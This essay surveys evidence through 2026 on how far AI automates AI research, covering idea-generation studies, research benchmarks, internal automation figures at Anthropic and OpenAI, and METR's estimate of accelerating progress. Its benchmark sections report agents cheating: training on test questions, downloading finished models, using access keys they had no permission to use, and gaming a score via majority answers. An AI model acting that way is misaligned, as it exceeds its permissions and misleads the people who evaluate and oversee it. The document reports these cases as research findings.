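But we can't safely assume steady progress for that long either. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and thirteen more years of that would multiply it by 67 million. No plausible budget could pay for this at anything like today's prices. Either progress will slow well before 2040, or something else, most likely AI's own contribution to research, will have to replace much of the growth in compute. Naam's argument that sustaining the pace takes exponentially more resources is therefore a problem for Smith's forecast as well as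 for an explosion.

If Smith is right, the dispute is mainly about time. People who fear that AI could escape human control, or put too much power in one company's hands, have reason to worry about very capable AI however it arrives. With steady progress, they would have years to study what goes wrong with each generation of models before a much stronger one arrived. In an explosion, several generations could arrive before a government had finished investigating the first, and the company that started the explosion could be years ahead of its competitors within months.

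## Whether AI can find research ideas as well as carry them out

The first disagreement between the main views is about where research ideas will come from. Lambert expects hypotheses and intuition to keep coming from people, while Patel thinks AI could get far by trying combinations of known ideas that people have missed. Researchers have been running experiments on this question since 2024. The results depend heavily on which part of research is tested, because an AI that is good at proposing ideas may still be bad at predicting which will work, carrying them out, judging the results or choosing the problem.

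### Ideas that looked better than they were

In the first large comparison, experts rated AI's research ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers who study language models to write one idea each, on topics such as reducing bias or factual errors. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a model then rewrote every idea in the same style to keep reviewers from recognizing the source by its style. The 79 expert reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

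The human experts' ideas were probably not their best. Most of the experts thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only slightly above the middle of their past ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent produced on each topic were distinct.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea without knowing whether it came from a person or the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts, who also didn't know the source, reviewed the papers. The table compares the average scores before and after the work.

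| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Once the projects were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell far more than scores for the human ones on every measure, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The AI ideas also finished below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that gap could be luck. The AI's early lead was therefore an illusion, but the study does not establish that people's ideas were better. Scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly related, which is also a reason to be cautious about expert opinions of untested ideas.

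Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven papers published in the previous ten weeks, so there was little follow-up work to copy. For each paper, the models proposed small experiments, five at a time, predicted the results and ranked the experiments. A separate AI then tried to run every experiment, whatever its rank.

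Judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. For the four larger models, the share was about three in five. The reviewers said that 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of.

The judges and reviewers were AI models, no human researchers did the same task for comparison, and each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one chip. But the results make it hard to argue that AI has no worthwhile ideas of its own.

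### Picking the ideas worth testing

Ideas are easy to come up with, so much of a good researcher's value lies in knowing which ones to test. Even experts can be bad at this. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance.

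Off-the-shelf models did no better than chance either. The team then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On the 45 pairs that the experts had tried, it got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22, but with so few pairs the size of its lead is uncertain.

Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering failed, leaving its accuracy at about 48%. The successful version seems to have learned something closer to an experienced researcher's intuition than to an argument it could explain. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that even small models can predict as well as frontier ones after this kind of training.

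General-purpose models show little of this skill when they choose among their own ideas. In Kanke's study, their forecasts were better than a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that an agent's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it had written down first. Reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably improve the forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well.

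AI companies could probably train better predictors, because they have records of their own experiments, including unpublished failures. But picking the better of two finished methods is easier than judging a new line of research, because someone has already developed both methods far enough to publish the results.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that an AI could also make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas. Whether this is practical depends on the price of an experiment. Suppose one in ten of an expert's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI's. To get ten successes, the expert needs 100 experiments and the AI needs 500. At $20 each, the AI's extra 400 experiments cost $8,000, which a company could easily afford, but at $100,000 each they cost $40 million. Good judgement is therefore worth most in large experiments, and Lambert expects people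 to keep control of those.

### Research with a score to improve

Testing many ideas is easiest when a computer can score each result. The blog post *What AAR Did* describes one such setup, Karpathy's autoresearch, in which a person provides a training script and a score, and a single agent keeps editing the script.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, ran a larger search of this kind on two problems: making a small model better at mathematics through post-training, and training a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In each round, an AI proposed dozens of ideas, wrote the code, and saw the results before proposing more. It combined earlier successes to form some of the new ideas and tried something different for others.

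| Problem | Starting method | Best AI method | Best human method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The two human results are very different standards. The mathematics score is the best from a Stanford class assignment, while the training time is the record in a public contest that has attracted experts since 2024. The models had at most ten rounds to match these results, but more rounds might not have helped much, because two of the three models soon stopped improving. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better methods.

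The team also tried training a model on the results of its own ideas. The model's average idea improved but its best did not, because it settled on a few simple changes that were easy to code. This is a serious weakness in research, where one excellent idea can be worth more than many decent ones.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests a more complete engineering job. An agent receives a base model, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on one H100 chip. It gets no starter code or human help, so it has to find the data, choose a training method and decide how to use the time. Epoch AI explains that the final score combines results for four base models and seven benchmarks.

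When the paper came out in March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' developers had trained. This gap is partly due to the developers having far more time and computing power. An agent could beat the developers when it had a narrower target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one small model to score 89% on a test of using software functions, higher than the official version.

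Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating data with access keys they had found but had no permission to use.

Other teams have since improved on these scores, mostly by organising the agents' work better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, a paper from November 2026, describes one system that keeps a tree of the datasets an agent has tried, and another that sets out steps for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo instead produces practice tasks from which a model can learn to do post-training itself. For now, part of the agents' ability still comes from the software that people build around the model.

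AI has other gaps in execution too. According to Chan and colleagues, for example, GPT-6 still fails research debugging tasks. Debugging is a different skill from improving a score because the agent has to work out why an experiment went badly, which a low score doesn't show.

### Whole research projects

The AI Scientist needed people to supply its research environments in 2024, but a newer version writes its own starting code. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave this version the theme of a workshop at a leading machine learning conference and submitted three of the papers it wrote to the workshop. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. They gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

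This was a modest success. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The AI carried out every stage of the research, but people provided the theme and chose the most promising outputs at each stage, without changing them.

The AI Scientist also reviews papers. It predicted conference decisions with 66% balanced accuracy on papers published after its training data ended, the same as human reviewers achieved in an earlier experiment. But when Si and colleagues asked an older version to separate the ideas that experts liked from those they didn't, it was right only 43.3% of the time. Better models may explain part of the difference. A finished paper is also easier to judge than a proposal because it has results to examine.

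Anthropic's experiments are closer to the work of an AI company. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only guidance comes from a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than they are. Results were scored on a scale where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

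Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could invent new methods and worked for a combined 800 hours. Still, the agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

Before the agents started, people chose the problem, prepared the data and decided how to score the results. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

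The best method also worked on new data, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when Anthropic tried the agents' work on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, it produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had found a method that suited the small models they worked with.

By August, agents no longer seemed to need people to give them research ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) in small models. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers and started 30 runs from those ideas. These runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

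This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can do without human ideas, but the agents still drew on human ideas because they all began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used a single published technique, according to Anthropic. The survey may have served the same purpose as the directions that people provided in April. So the experiment shows that agents can choose well among known approaches and improve them, but it is weaker evidence that they can find new ones.

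The agents' best methods also beat the researchers' best ideas, but the comparison was unequal. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts.

A trial on a much larger model was more successful than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. AI can therefore improve the kind of models that companies sell, at least on problems with good tests.

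In both studies, some agents tried to get a high score without solving the problem. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. In the August study, an AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anyone who looked only at the scores might have mistaken some of these tricks for discoveries.

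### Choosing the problem

People chose the general problem in all of these projects, and they seem to do the same at the leading companies. Kanke cites a METR assessment of agents inside four of these companies, which found no evidence that any company relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The companies may just be cautious, but there is also evidence that AI is not yet good at this part of research.

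Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave agents the literature in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Papers by people in the same area rarely share an idea, so the team took how closely the 2026 papers matched one another as the human level. The agents' proposals reached 26% of that level for the literature they cited and only 18% for their ideas.

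Surprisingly, the agents matched human papers much more often on the problem and the reasons for working on it than on the concrete approach and research plan. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap.

Ideas that nobody else is working on could be original rather than bad. To check, the team asked experts to compare AI proposals with real papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were furthest behind on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI, because the human authors had already done their experiments and could leave out ideas that failed. The models also included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may understate what the best models can do.

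The better models in Kanke's study rarely opened new directions either. Across all six models, about 66% of the experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% began a direction that the paper hinted at. For one paper, the four larger models worked both alone and as teams, and in all eight cases they wrote down the same experiment first. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, a paper from May 2026, similarly found that AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the forefront of a field the following year, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same work.

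Agents that tend to follow the literature can still be very useful to a company with a long list of known problems. They are less likely to find the next paradigm, which Lambert thinks progress will eventually need.

### Who chose the question in mathematics

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has now found ideas that specialists had missed for decades. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the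 three-dimensional case only in 2025.

The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which overturned two standard assumptions in computer science. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. One assumption was about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For the first problem, researchers had assumed that no method could search a list of n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. The new method needs about n^1.9992. Even for a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, but many other results rested on the assumption that no such saving was possible.

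In December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026).

| Result | Where the question came from | Who found the proof |
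|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | A conjecture from 1991 | OpenAI's models |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Two standard assumptions in the field | An Anthropic model; two researchers then improved the proof |
| A case of Cohen–Lenstra | Predictions from the 1980s | AI agents, with a mathematician's guidance |

AI can now do more than carry out other people's ideas. The 3SUM result is especially hard to explain as following the literature, because the literature suggested the opposite. But people had already asked all three questions. A famous conjecture is already stated exactly, and people widely agree that an answer would matter, so the AI did not have to formulate the problem or work out whether it was important.

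Success at proofs may not carry over to research with less clear goals. A formal proof leaves almost no room for doubt, and a theorem stays true wherever people apply it. A better score in AI research is less conclusive, because the method may have exploited a flaw in the test or work only on small models, as Anthropic's April trial suggests. The AI then has to decide which further experiments would show whether the method works more generally.

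Patel argues that AI research also has good measures, which is a reasonable basis for expecting AI to improve existing training methods. His argument is less convincing for goals such as making a model a better research collaborator, because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as better.

### What is left of "a tool, not a researcher"

The older claim that people must supply the ideas no longer holds for problems with a clear test. The stronger claim in late 2026 is that people still decide which problems matter, build the tests and make sure that a high score means what it appears to mean. This leaves AI a research tool by a strict definition, but greatly changes how much human time each idea requires.

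In the 100-hour project, people spent 30 hours thinking about a single idea. Suppose they instead spend 300 hours building a good test, and agents use it to try 150 ideas. Human time falls to two hours per idea, so people could test up to 15 times as many ideas in the same amount of human time. The gain in useful results would be smaller, because many of the 150 ideas would be similar and most would fail. But Lambert's argument depends on people having to think of each idea themselves, and they would no longer have to.

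Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest having people choose or build the tests, agents look for promising methods, and people refine the best ones.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that people and AI should instead share every stage of research, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They say this would be faster and safer than leaving AI to improve itself. In the August experiment, starting from a researcher's idea did not help the agents, which is some evidence against the claim about speed but not the one about safety. The agents' attempts to cheat are a good reason for people to keep checking the work.

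The next advance to look for is AI building the tests as well. An automated researcher would have to notice a weakness that nobody had asked it to fix, devise a way to measure it, and find an improvement that still worked in a full-size model. Claude Sonnet 5 came close to the last step in August, but people had chosen the weaknesses and provided the tests.

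## How much AI research AI now does

In mid-2026, by Anthropic's own figures, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's new code, led about a quarter of its AI research, and did none of that research without a person. The figures differ widely because they measure different things, and only some of them have much to do with how fast research gets done.

### The index behind the 26%

The figure of about a quarter comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote in September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of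 task and how much they use AI. A separate copy of Claude rated each kind from 0 to 5 on a scale Epoch AI proposed.

The scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI does the task with nobody involved. Claude "leads" a task at level 4, meaning it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The table gives the results for August 2026.

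| Claude's role | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| None, or assistance only | Under 10% |
| Collaboration with a person | About 64% |
| Leads, with a person supervising | About 26% |
| Works with no person involved | 0% |

In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. The share rose sharply in six months, but part of the rise may come from how the scale is divided. If many tasks were just below level 4 in the spring, a slightly better model could have moved them all up to it.

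Claude also did the rating, which is a weakness. Junghwan Park (2026) notes in a summary for the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR that outsiders, or another company's model, would need to check Claude's ratings. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators the access they need to do this.

By the strict definition, work at level 4 still uses AI as a research tool, because a person sets the task and supervises it, though the supervision can be light. Park reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. Automated monitors check what agents do, and people review only the 50 or so most worrying transcripts each week. Those reviews look for dangerous behaviour, not weak research. The staff who assigned the work do their own checking, but they can't read everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing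 at Anthropic*, found that reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Employees have started building tools to keep track of their agents instead.

### Why code share overstates research share

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. The count is probably a little low, since some of the remaining lines came from other software and not from people.

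Still, writing code is only part of research. Suppose that in the 100-hour project, 30 of the 70 hours of execution are spent writing code. If Claude saves 80% of that time, or 24 hours, and checking the code takes five, the project takes 81 hours instead of 100. The researcher gets about 1.2 times as much done, even though AI has written four-fifths of the code.

AI can write a large share of the code without making engineers any more productive. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day could still write 100 while Claude adds 400 lines of small tools that nobody strictly needed. Claude would then have written 80% of the code, but the important work would be no further along. This is why Redwood Research guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. One reader objected that counting only code that companies accept should filter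 out the unneeded code.

Counting accepted code helps, but a company can accept code it would never have paid a person to write. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time, since otherwise someone would have started on them sooner.

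The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Working code can also fall short of what a team wants. METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and they would have rejected about half. Those changes came from 2024 and 2025 models, and many Anthropic staff now rate Claude's code about as highly as their colleagues', so poor quality is probably a smaller problem than it was. The volume of code has become a bigger problem, because Claude writes it faster than people can review it. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change, but Anthropic found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

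### OpenAI's agents and the people who steer them

OpenAI counts hours and tasks instead of rating its work on a scale. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

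By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who left one agent running day and night would use three a day. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues counted six hours of interactive agent work for every employee hour in August. Neither ratio measures how much useful work the agents did, since an hour spent retrying a broken script counts as much as an hour spent finding a better training method.

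The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices that outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is comparable to a salary. OpenAI does not pay customer prices for its own models, and its researchers pay nothing, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much the researchers value the agents.

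OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by stage of research, again using categories from Epoch AI. In January, most of it was code. By August, agents were producing more at every stage, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring running experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. That small share is weak evidence by itself, because OpenAI measured output in tokens and a decision to drop a project can take one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

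The agents' technical help seems to have made a difference. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. A researcher who gets an answer from an agent in minutes doesn't have to wait for a colleague, and the colleague can work on something else. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company had much more compute by then, so the increase can't all be due to the agents.

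People disagree most about how to interpret OpenAI's chart of success rates. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. Yet in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once. Naam interprets the data as showing that AI automates only short stretches of research.

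A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an agent completes half of its day-long tasks without help, which is slightly better than the chart suggests. If a project consists of five independent tasks of this kind, the agent will finish the week's work alone about 3% of the time. But the chart only counts interventions and doesn't show how long they take. If each takes a researcher two minutes, the agent still saves nearly the whole week. The data are good evidence that AI can't yet replace the researcher, but we can't learn much from them about how much of the researcher's time it saves.

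The chart also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. These probably include much of the exploratory work, where it can take months to find out whether a result was any good.

Anthropic's figures look better, but they are for coding tasks that are "open-ended" in the sense that nobody has specified the problem clearly, and such tasks can still have an obvious end point. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if nobody had to correct Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. Claude could tell it was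 done because the crashes stopped.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can decide what to do next when the goal is less obvious. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

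The researchers had chosen badly in those cases. In 127 other cases where they had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose badly at one step in ten, a model with those two success rates would improve on their choice at about a quarter of all steps. Such a model would be useful for a second opinion, but a company would be unwise to let it run the project.

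### How much faster people work

The simplest way to measure uplift is to have people do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR ran such a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have changed so much that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the misjudgement is still relevant because much of the evidence on uplift since then consists of people's opinions of their own productivity.

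METR's follow-up in 2026 suggested a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. They tended to withhold the tasks where AI helped most, so the study probably underestimated the benefit. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to recruit people for the comparison group.

Surveys avoid that problem. *Anthropic Study* (2025), a news article, says that Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% gain in productivity in late 2025, compared with 20% a year earlier. They said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and that 27% of what they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The fourfold estimate of uplift is their median answer. Anthropic expected the true figure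 to be somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains.

METR has also criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey. In February, Anthropic cited staff answers as evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR replied in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

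Anthropic used that survey to argue that AI was not yet doing too much, while people usually cite the fourfold figure to show how much it does. METR's doubts about how well people can answer such questions apply to both. A bigger sample would make the median more precise, but it would not help staff imagine their week without AI.

Wilmers and colleagues have better evidence that the gain is real. They followed the same employees over time and found that the employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But the study measured output by things such as code written and contracts processed. People may also adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it.

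Anthropic claims less for its research as a whole. Its August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

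Researchers also disagree about how much faster people must work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take an uplift roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement much lower, at people working about five times as fast. If so, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to double speed in March, but Redwood doubts that the gain was that large.

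### What a 26% share means for speed

Claude leads 26% of the research and also helps with most of the rest, so the overall speedup can't be calculated from the 26% alone. That share doesn't imply that research is 26% faster, or that it is a third faster if the part Claude leads now takes no human time.

Suppose the shares in Anthropic's index reflect how long the tasks would take people without AI, that tasks Claude leads take a tenth of that time, and that the last 10% of the work takes as long as before. The remaining unknown is how much time people save when they collaborate with Claude. The table shows how many times more work each person would get done if Claude collaborated on 90% of the work and led none, and if it led 26% and collaborated on 64%.

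| Human time saved by collaborating | Claude leads none | Claude leads 26% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| A fifth | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Three-quarters | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The same 26% is consistent with gains ranging from modest to nearly the fourfold gain that staff reported. Most of the difference comes from the collaborative work, which gets much less attention. A rise from zero to 26% increases output by 14% to 31%, with the smallest gain where Claude was already saving people the most time. So even if the rise since February is entirely real, it may have increased each researcher's output only modestly.

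The true gain could also be smaller than the table suggests. Anthropic sampled tasks from July, when staff were already using Claude for work they would once have skipped. If Claude leads many of those extra tasks, they raise its share of the work without freeing any human time. Supervision could also take much more than a tenth of the usual time, particularly when a mistake would ruin an expensive experiment.

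If Claude led all of the work and supervision still took a tenth of the usual time, each person would get ten times as much done. Cutting supervision to a hundredth of the usual time would raise that to 100 times as much, but Anthropic's index would stay at 100% led by Claude until some of the work reached level 5.

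## Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI progress has been linear, a straight line should fit the record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models' results and checked how well each predicted the later models' results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a specific date.

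On three of the measures, two straight lines fit the data better than one, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the line for earlier models. Only WeirdML showed no speed-up, and it had just a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

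Progress since 2023 has not followed one straight line, even on a scale where steady progress would. It sped up when human researchers began to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and let models use more computation on each answer. AI probably did little to cause this first speed-up, so a speed-up alone does not show that AI is improving itself.

METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could do tasks that take a programmer four minutes in March 2023, o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024, and GPT-5 could do three-hour tasks in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and in under four months between o1 and GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes in February 2026, which is about one doubling every three months since GPT-5.

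An early 2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, compared METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, with the trend for models from 2024 and 2025, in which it doubled about every 3.5 months. At the faster rate, the horizon grows tenfold a year instead of about threefold. The essay predicted a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base and could not keep doing so once it took up much of their compute. Readers replied that the trend already looked closer to the original rate if models had to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time.

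METR's time horizon has become less useful for judging whether AI progress has sped up. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 16 hours or more, which Anthropic notes is near the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. Without longer tasks, METR can't tell whether later models have stayed on the trend.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence about the past year comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

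The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Claude models' scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period includes the first reasoning models, so this would be in addition to the 2024 speed-up.

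Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the old pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump a less convincing explanation. METR dated these models by when most employees could use them, as Markus Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

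Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic catching up.

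Todd ran into the same problem in the spring. On AECI, Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months, but when someone converted its score to Epoch's scale, it was roughly on trend. A reader pointed out that both comparisons used the same data from Anthropic, so the results differed because of which models Mythos was compared with. It looked like a large jump from earlier Claude models but fairly ordinary next to the best models from every company. The 1.9 figure matters because an intelligence explosion could start inside a single company, but 1.4 better reflects how much the whole field has sped up.

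### What caused the speed-up

Training compute has been growing for years, so it could raise the pace of AI progress only by growing faster than before. Anthropic gave METR data on the compute used for each kind of training, and METR is confident that faster growth did not cause the acceleration.

Compute is also unlikely to explain all of the speedup. Based on Ho and colleagues' estimates, a normal year of progress takes about 26 times as much effective compute, so two years of progress in one would take 26 × 26, or 676 times as much. If algorithms still contributed their usual factor of six, training compute would have to grow more than a hundredfold in a year. Anthropic could not have bought that much, though a smaller increase could have contributed.

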